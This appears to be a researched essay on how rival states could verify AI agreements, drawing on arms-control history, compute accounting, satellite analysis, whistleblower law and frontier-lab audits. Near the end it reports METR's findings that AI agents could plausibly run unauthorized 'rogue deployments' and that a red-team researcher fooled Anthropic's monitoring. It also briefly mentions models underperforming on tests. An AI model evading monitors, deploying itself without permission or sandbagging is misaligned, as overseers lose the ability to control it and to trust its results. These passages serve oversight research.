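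By the 1970s, peaceful spacecraft had become harder to tell apart from weapons, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration concluded that inspections would reveal too much about American space systems.

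Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments will use AI in so many ways that access to one system could reveal a lot about others. But AI is not among the 24 technologies they classified, so they are forecasting by analogy. They also classified those technologies knowing how past talks had ended, which could make their scheme look more reliable than it is. Their forecast is about inspecting algorithms, but the large data centres that train AI models are easier to see. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places these data centres somewhere between missiles and biotechnology.

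Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how they use such technologies instead of what they possess. States would not have to open their laboratories to inspectors, but others would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules would therefore be a poor way to stop a state from building a dangerous AI system.

### Open Skies and the test ban

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told him it was a plan for espionage. The offer was lopsided, because Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and published maps, while the Americans knew little about where Soviet bases were. Photographs would also have exposed how few heavy bombers the Soviet Union had, a number it exaggerated at an air display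 that summer. Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets wouldn't accept, so the episode is weak evidence of what a more balanced offer could have achieved.

The American and Soviet governments came closer to agreeing on inspections in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which both countries then continued for decades.

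Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. If there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have about a 4% chance of including the site of a particular secret test, and seven would have a 10% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not.

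Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she argues that deciding what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion the instruments will detect and how often they will raise a false alarm, but politicians have to decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Critics of the test ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both positions had some scientific support.

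Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic opponents often block agreements, but they think the trade-off between transparency and security explains why. If inspections exposed no secrets, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1963 talks fit Gallagher's account better. Both governments had accepted some inspections in principle, and four more visits a year probably would not have revealed much more about the Soviet armed forces.

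### Germs, chemicals and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, although Melman had thought that a single leak could expose a secret arsenal.

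Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention but failed in 2001. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. He also blames ordinary political disputes over export controls and biodefense research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors. They verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, the last of which the United States finished destroying in 2023. States accepted inspection even though the chemical industry is as widespread as biotechnology and companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Chemical weapons belonged to specialized military units, so inspecting them revealed little about the rest of an army. States also had less to lose by giving up weapons that were not especially effective.

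Inspectors are much better at checking what a state declares than at finding what it hides. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

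The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is probably the best example of rivals agreeing on a tolerable level of access. It banned a class of missiles that sat on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

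From 1986, negotiators looked for a narrower arrangement. They agreed to continuous monitoring at the gates of a missile factory, with a sensor that could check whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States accepted that risk. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and Vaynman and Volpe think this time limit helped both sides accept them. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

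The Soviet political leadership had also changed its mind about the risk. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concluded that the generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that some embarrassment for them would hardly affect the balance of power. The secrets in Soviet factories were the same as before, but new leaders judged them less important. How much access a state can safely allow therefore seems to be partly a political judgment.

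### Open Skies again, and New START

Eisenhower's idea returned after the Cold War. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 eventually let more than 30 countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. Host-country officials joined each flight, and every member could get copies of the pictures, which were sharp enough to show a recognizable tank but not fine detail. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over some areas. Russia left in 2021 because it feared that America's allies would pass their pictures to Washington.

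New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. Satellites can't see inside a missile's nose cone, so the treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. It was the first treaty to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and by February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about the location and movement of their weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

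Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

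Satellites could still show that Russia was not building a much larger force, and the State Department reported no large-scale breach. But the department's report for 2024 said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. A small excess would hardly have changed the military balance, but without inspectors nobody could tell whether there had been one.

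New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister then said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. On 19 November, he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limiting weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). There were still no negotiations in December (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

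### Did openness cause good relations or follow them?

The timing suggests that openness mostly followed better relations. The Soviet Union accepted INF inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to improve relations with the West, and the Open Skies Treaty came after the Cold War had ended. Years of inspections under New START didn't prevent the dispute over Ukraine, which then ended the inspections. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023 because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

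Sceptics conclude that states accept inspection only when it is hardly needed. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider essential to their goals. It adds that the United States tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement, and gives this as one reason such agreements can damage American security (NIPP 2026).

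Some bitter enemies have accepted limited inspection, though it may do little to reconcile them. The armistice that halted the Korean War in 1953 let neutral teams check at designated ports whether either side was bringing in new weapons. About three years later, the American-led command in the South ended the inspections there, accusing the North of violations.

Political change within one country may explain both better relations and greater openness. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise fits this account, which would also explain why INF inspections became acceptable within a few years although the missiles had hardly changed.

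Better relations helped the two sides settle most of the INF Treaty's terms before they agreed on inspections, but they still needed a way to check the missiles without exposing everything else in the factory. The argument over access delayed the treaty until almost the last moment.

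## How much of a state's AI work can a rival verify?

The INF negotiators needed to check one kind of missile leaving one factory. A government worried about a rival's AI would want to know about its data centres, chips, training runs, finished models, safety tests and research. Data centres can cover many hectares, but finished models are computer files, and some research exists only in researchers' heads.

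Most plans begin with declarations. Companies or governments report what they own and what they are doing with it, and inspectors check the reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four questions:

- Did each declared training run or other use happen as described?
- Did it obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
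- Does anyone have a large stock of chips that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three kinds but only 30% of a fourth, the system will catch such a state only about 30% of the time.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Monitoring smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computing, and small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors.

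### Data centres and electricity

A government can see a rival's large data centres without asking permission. Satellite pictures show buildings and power lines, and infrared pictures show waste heat. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a site that draws 140 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 of them. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an analyst also has to guess which chips are inside.

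Even a correct guess doesn't show what the chips are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that satellites and spies can't reliably show whether a rival is obeying rules about AI development. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, partly because developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites.

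Inspectors on the ground can learn much more. They could visit during construction to check that a data centre has no hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Later they could count the equipment and leave sealed cameras behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but it takes a lot of labour and inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. The strictest form, which includes surprise visits and taking sample chips apart, is not yet feasible.

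The inspectors would probably come from the rival government. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 31 arms control agreements, shows that the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 arrangements under two-party agreements. Agreements among many states used outside bodies much more often.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track than models because nobody can copy them and only a few factories make the advanced ones. If a country has 5 million chips and auditors can account for 4.9 million, a secret project can have at most 100,000, unless it has a supply that nobody knew about. This limit is useful because it is otherwise very hard to prove that something doesn't exist. But 100,000 chips is far more than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

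To keep such accounts, auditors would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the chips. If 2% were missing, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Tracing the millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept such records is the hard part. Plan A would move those chips into its licensed whitesites.

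A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted computer sends it a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was far from there, but not its exact location.

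In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced American chips sold abroad, mainly to stop smuggling to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to track advanced chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and that building them in would help hackers.

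American supporters of the bill wanted to be sure that chips stayed where the law allowed, but Chinese officials saw a way for a foreign government to find their computers and perhaps switch them off. Their alarm may have been partly tactical, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The proposal would have given China no way to check on American chips, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would respond to a reciprocal arrangement. It suggests, though, that Chinese officials would be reluctant to rely on monitoring equipment built into American chips.

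Armed forces have another reason to object, because an enemy could use a list of chip locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in movable containers with monitoring equipment inside, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. Harack and colleagues list this among the ideas that need more research.

### Following one training run

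Suppose a company declares that it will train a model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company says it will use 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they can do about 6.2 × 10²⁵, so the declaration is plausible. The check might then go as follows, combining the Oxford report's scheme with details from other proposals:

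1. Before training, the company writes a plan containing the data, the algorithm, the settings and the model's starting values. It keeps the plan secret but gives inspectors a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the plan would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the plan. The company has now committed itself to the plan without revealing it.
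2. During training, devices called network taps calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire that carries information to or from the outside world. Meters record how much power the chips use. Seals and cameras make the records tamper-evident, which means that interference would leave signs.
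3. The company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model.
4. Afterwards, inspectors pick parts of the run at random. The company sends the data for those parts to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and both guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier hashes, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the saved copies.
5. The same computers check whether the model breaks any of the agreement's rules, for example by exceeding a size limit or using forbidden data.
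6. Only the verdict leaves the building.

If the company had divided the run into 10,000 parts and falsified 1% of them, inspectors would have to repeat only 300 parts, or 3% of the work, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one false part. But two honest runs of the same calculation can differ slightly because of the hardware, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Researchers are still working on tests for false records that might pass inspection.

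The power readings also help show whether the chips were doing anything besides the declared run. If the chips worked at full speed for 90 days but the declared run needed only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the computing would be unexplained.

Another approach is cryptographic attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which program it ran and on what data. Some AI chips already have features of this kind, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Attestation could give inspectors much more detail than a power meter.

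Experts disagree about how far to trust these chip features. Harack and colleagues think existing ones could allow verification to start quickly, but want more research on security. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could defeat current versions. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024, according to Intel. Flaws in a chip's design are often permanent, so fixing them could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

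Separate devices may be easier for both sides to accept. They can be simple, and older factories can make them, so each government could examine the design and take samples apart. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that could be added quickly to existing data centres and wouldn't need any chip that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions:

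| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some exist, but probably not secure enough | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Needs development | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare chips' activity with declared work | Needs development | Imprecise |
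| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could start soon | Those involved may all stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Three independent layers of verification that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance. Real layers wouldn't be fully independent, but they can also strengthen one another. For example, someone who wanted to tamper with a chip would probably need help from engineers, who might reveal the plan.

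Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. A crash programme for a few important data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system covering more chips one to three years. These estimates assume strong political support and depend on the neutral data centre, which would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has publicly solved its security problems.

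### Capabilities and safety practice

Even if inspectors could measure every large training run perfectly, they wouldn't know how capable the resulting models were. Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute, and a model can become more capable after training, for instance if its developer gives it more computing power to reason through each problem. Daley therefore calls training compute a useful warning sign for the near term but not a permanent measure of capability.

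Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead show governments what the newest systems can do, in time to prepare defenses before such systems spread.

Inspectors could test the models directly in a secure facility. A state can easily prove that its model has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that a model lacks one is much harder. A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, because the testers asked in the wrong way or because it is performing below its real ability. And inspectors can test only the models they know about.

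Safety practice is easier to check in some respects. The neutral data centre could confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests on the declared model and reported the results accurately, or that it left forbidden data out of training. But these checks show only that the developer followed the rules. Baker and colleagues say that how to write rules that prevent harm is an unsolved problem, so a rival might learn that a company had completed every required test and still have good reason to worry about the model.

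### Research ideas

Ideas are the hardest thing to verify. A new training method may fit in a few pages of code, and a researcher can memorize it. Harack and colleagues think governing algorithms would require controls on the people who develop them, and that monitoring all those people is probably infeasible.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach, listing 28 possible verification methods. They aim to find secret projects, monitor organisations that have declared risky work, check how declared chips are used, or stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. The paper ranks them using its authors' informal judgment of costs and benefits, not trials.

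The best evidence would often come from people who know about the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and many others must have known something about these projects. But only a handful of researchers may work on a single promising idea, and as AI systems take over more of the research, even a large project will have fewer people who could report it. This is a particular problem for the research ban in the MIRI treaty, which depends heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

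### Revealing one fact and nothing else

Inspectors checking whether a data centre's owner is keeping a promise could learn far more than that. Structured transparency is meant to prevent this by controlling how monitors collect, process and share information, so that they learn an agreed fact and as little else as possible.

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, so inspectors didn't have to look inside. According to the paper, AI has no similar measurement that experts would all accept as proof of whether a system is dangerous.

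*Security without Dystopia* lists several ways to limit what monitors learn. A system can restrict the kinds of questions they ask, delay the answers, or require several parties to approve a deeper investigation. It can also limit the number of questions. An inspector who could repeatedly ask whether a training run was larger than a given figure, choosing a new figure each time, could narrow down its size to about one part in a million with 20 yes-or-no answers. If the treaty fixed the figure and allowed one question per run, the inspector would learn only whether the run was larger than that figure.

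The ideal would be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you want to convince a color-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him, are different colors. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If you couldn't tell them apart, you would have only about a one in a thousand chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, without revealing to him which is red.

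A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret AI model passed a required test without revealing the model. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that the proof should also be succinct, meaning much quicker to check than redoing the work. Such proofs aren't yet practical for checking everything a large data centre does. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes repeating calculations and guarding the equipment, then switching to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable".

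Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The measured evidence for this is still narrow. According to Daley, recent work on minimal disclosure showed how to measure and reduce leaks in six tightly defined verification tasks. It did not test a whole inspection system against a hostile government, which could combine the results with what its spies already knew.

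### How the problems feed each other

Daley's main argument is that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. He imagines a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Even this could get stuck in a loop:

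1. Each government fears that monitoring will help the other to spy, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. With less information, monitors are less sure that nobody is cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home point to this doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Improvements in AI monitoring could make governments less willing to be monitored. A system that is good at finding a forbidden training run in a set of records would probably also be good at working out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Governments would also have to consider what a rival with better AI might learn from the same records in five years.

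Each step has a precedent. Coe and Vaynman describe the fear of exposure, and opponents used technical doubts in the 1963 test ban talks. But Daley doesn't offer a historical case in which the whole loop occurred, and negotiators can sometimes break it, as they did in the INF talks by settling for narrower inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about AI for similar reasons. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators solved. He suggests starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted an agreement.

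Daley doesn't think anyone can remove the loop entirely, but he suggests two ways to slow it down. Monitoring systems should let the inspected country check what information they collect, keep and pass on, so that it doesn't have to trust the inspectors' promises. Scientists from both sides should also test the methods together before governments settle on their demands, and publish how likely each method is to miss a violation. Opponents would then find it harder to treat every imaginable way of cheating as a fatal flaw.

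An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests, and these methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. Daley warns that there won't be that much time for AI, and proposes short rounds of testing that laboratories and scientists could begin unofficially.

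## Can citizens, employees and outside auditors do the watching?

Official inspectors can't start work until governments agree to admit them. Employees, private analysts and outside auditors don't need that permission, and they have already revealed things about AI that companies hadn't announced. Employees see the most, but they can lose their jobs for talking. Analysts who buy satellite pictures risk very little but see only the outsides of buildings. Auditors can look inside, but usually on terms the company sets.

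### Employees who speak out

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind Plan A, left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it. He refused, risking shares he had already earned. Journalists reported the terms a month later, and OpenAI dropped them. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff take concerns to regulators and, if that failed, to the public. These disclosures were mostly about contracts and management, so a rival government would have learned little about what OpenAI's unreleased models could do.

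Speaking out is still risky for employees. In June 2026 a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI sued the company, claiming that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October, Koch argued that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of self-policing (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). The engineer's claim is unproven and Koch is an advocate for whistleblowers, so we can't tell from either why the companies dismissed these people. But other employees who read about such cases may well keep quiet.

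Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. They suit AI poorly because many of its most serious risks aren't yet illegal, as Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

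The bill also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Another federal draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines whistleblower protection with independent audits. California already has a whistleblower law, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who found a problem outside her own work might not qualify.

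None of this gives a foreign government a source. The laws protect people who go to American officials or to their own managers, but an employee who informed Beijing could be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. Rotblat wanted scientists to put mankind before their country, but no American or Chinese law protects someone who does. A Chinese engineer would take a bigger risk, because China's secrecy laws are broad and its newspapers couldn't freely publish the story.

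### Counting fans from space

The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres, which it set up because the true size and progress of these sites had been hard for outsiders to discover (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the analysts work:

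1. They look for possible sites in news reports, company announcements and pictures of freshly cleared land.
2. They check for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
3. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units. This shows roughly how much heat the equipment can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use.
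4. They work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip needs.

At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The site's permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Where they had another figure to compare with, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had used some of the same data to adjust their method, so it may be less accurate on new sites. They once mistook the type of cooler at a Microsoft data centre and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

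The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders cleared the land after an official ceremony. In June 2025, colored smears in a satellite picture showed that the fans on one building were turning. By May 2026 there were cars outside another. A local government notice then showed that the builders had filed completion papers for a further building in September. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s by August 2026.

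Horinger, in China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This might reassure an American official who feared a huge Chinese build-up, but a Chinese official could use the same database to learn how much larger the American site is.

Outsiders can also use satellite pictures to check what companies claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies at both. Commercial pictures cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a newspaper or local campaign group could afford to do the same.

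Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Analysts often can't tell which AI company is renting a site. They also rely heavily on building and pollution permits, which many American local governments put online but governments elsewhere often don't. Most of the sites in the database are American.

### Auditors and their terms

Auditors can examine what satellites can't see, including unreleased models. In early 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for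 it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Since Anthropic can read much of its models' reasoning, METR thought a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

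The companies controlled much of what METR could ask and publish, as Cotra complained when she argued for total research transparency. Her account in Planned Obsolescence says that for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. During the three weeks at Anthropic, the researcher had to hide how the exercise was going from his own manager. When METR could finally consult more people, they raised many points that the small group had missed. The secrecy therefore probably made the analysis worse as well as slower. METR also had to take some answers on trust, such as the companies' statements that their models didn't reason in neuralese.

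Outside review can still change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research. It released two versions of its review and explained how they differed, so readers could see that the argument had changed during the review. METR expected Anthropic to make similar changes to its public report.

These audits were voluntary, and no Chinese company took part in the Frontier Risk Report. As in Ding's model, the safety warning also revealed progress, because Chinese officials could still read in the report that agents inside American companies were finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

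How far an outsider should trust an audit depends on how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly trusting what the company tells them | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
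| AAL-2 | Spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Check constantly for deception, with surprise inspections and tests on sample chips | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

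The dates for the top two levels assume large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call an earlier METR review of Anthropic one of the first AAL-1 audits. The Frontier Risk Report went further in some ways by covering several companies and their internal use of AI, but it still relied partly on the companies' word.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. An auditor who saw only the chatbot would miss the hidden models that worry a rival government most.

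They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and think it may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on safety. They write that even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes were very high. A rival government would surely be that sceptical. Today's audits might reassure a customer or an insurer, but they fall far short of what would reassure the Chinese government.

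### How likely must exposure be?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model whether developers would be more careful if outsiders sometimes exposed careless ones. Two developers race through a fixed number of rounds to reach a large prize. In each round they also share a market worth *b*. A safe developer pays *c* for precautions. An unsafe one skips them and works *s* times as fast, so it wins more of the market. In each round, outsiders catch an unsafe developer with probability *p*. Customers then reject its products, so it earns nothing that round.

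| Developer | Rival | Developer's income per round | If *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4(1 − *p*) |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *pb* − *c* | 0.6 + 2.4*p* |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*²)*b*/2 | 2(1 − *p*²) |

Against a safe rival, cutting corners stops being the better choice when 2.4(1 − *p*) falls below 1, which happens once *p* exceeds 58%. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is only 43%, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever outsiders expose its rival. Between 43% and 58%, a developer does better by cutting corners if its rival is safe and by staying safe if its rival cuts corners.

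These thresholds leave out the final prize and the risk of an accident. If the race is very long, say a million rounds for a prize of 10,000, the prize barely matters. In the model, a developer that always cuts corners also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If that risk is 40%, the exposure threshold against a safe rival falls from 58% to about 31%.

In a short race, the prize is almost all that matters. Suppose there are only 100 rounds. Two safe developers would each get 50 a round from sharing the prize and 1 a round from the market. A developer that cut corners against a safe rival would finish in about 67 rounds and take the whole prize, worth 150 a round. If it were certain to be found out, it would lose only 2.4 a round. Cutting corners therefore gives the higher payoff unless the chance of disaster is above about two-thirds, whether or not anyone is watching.

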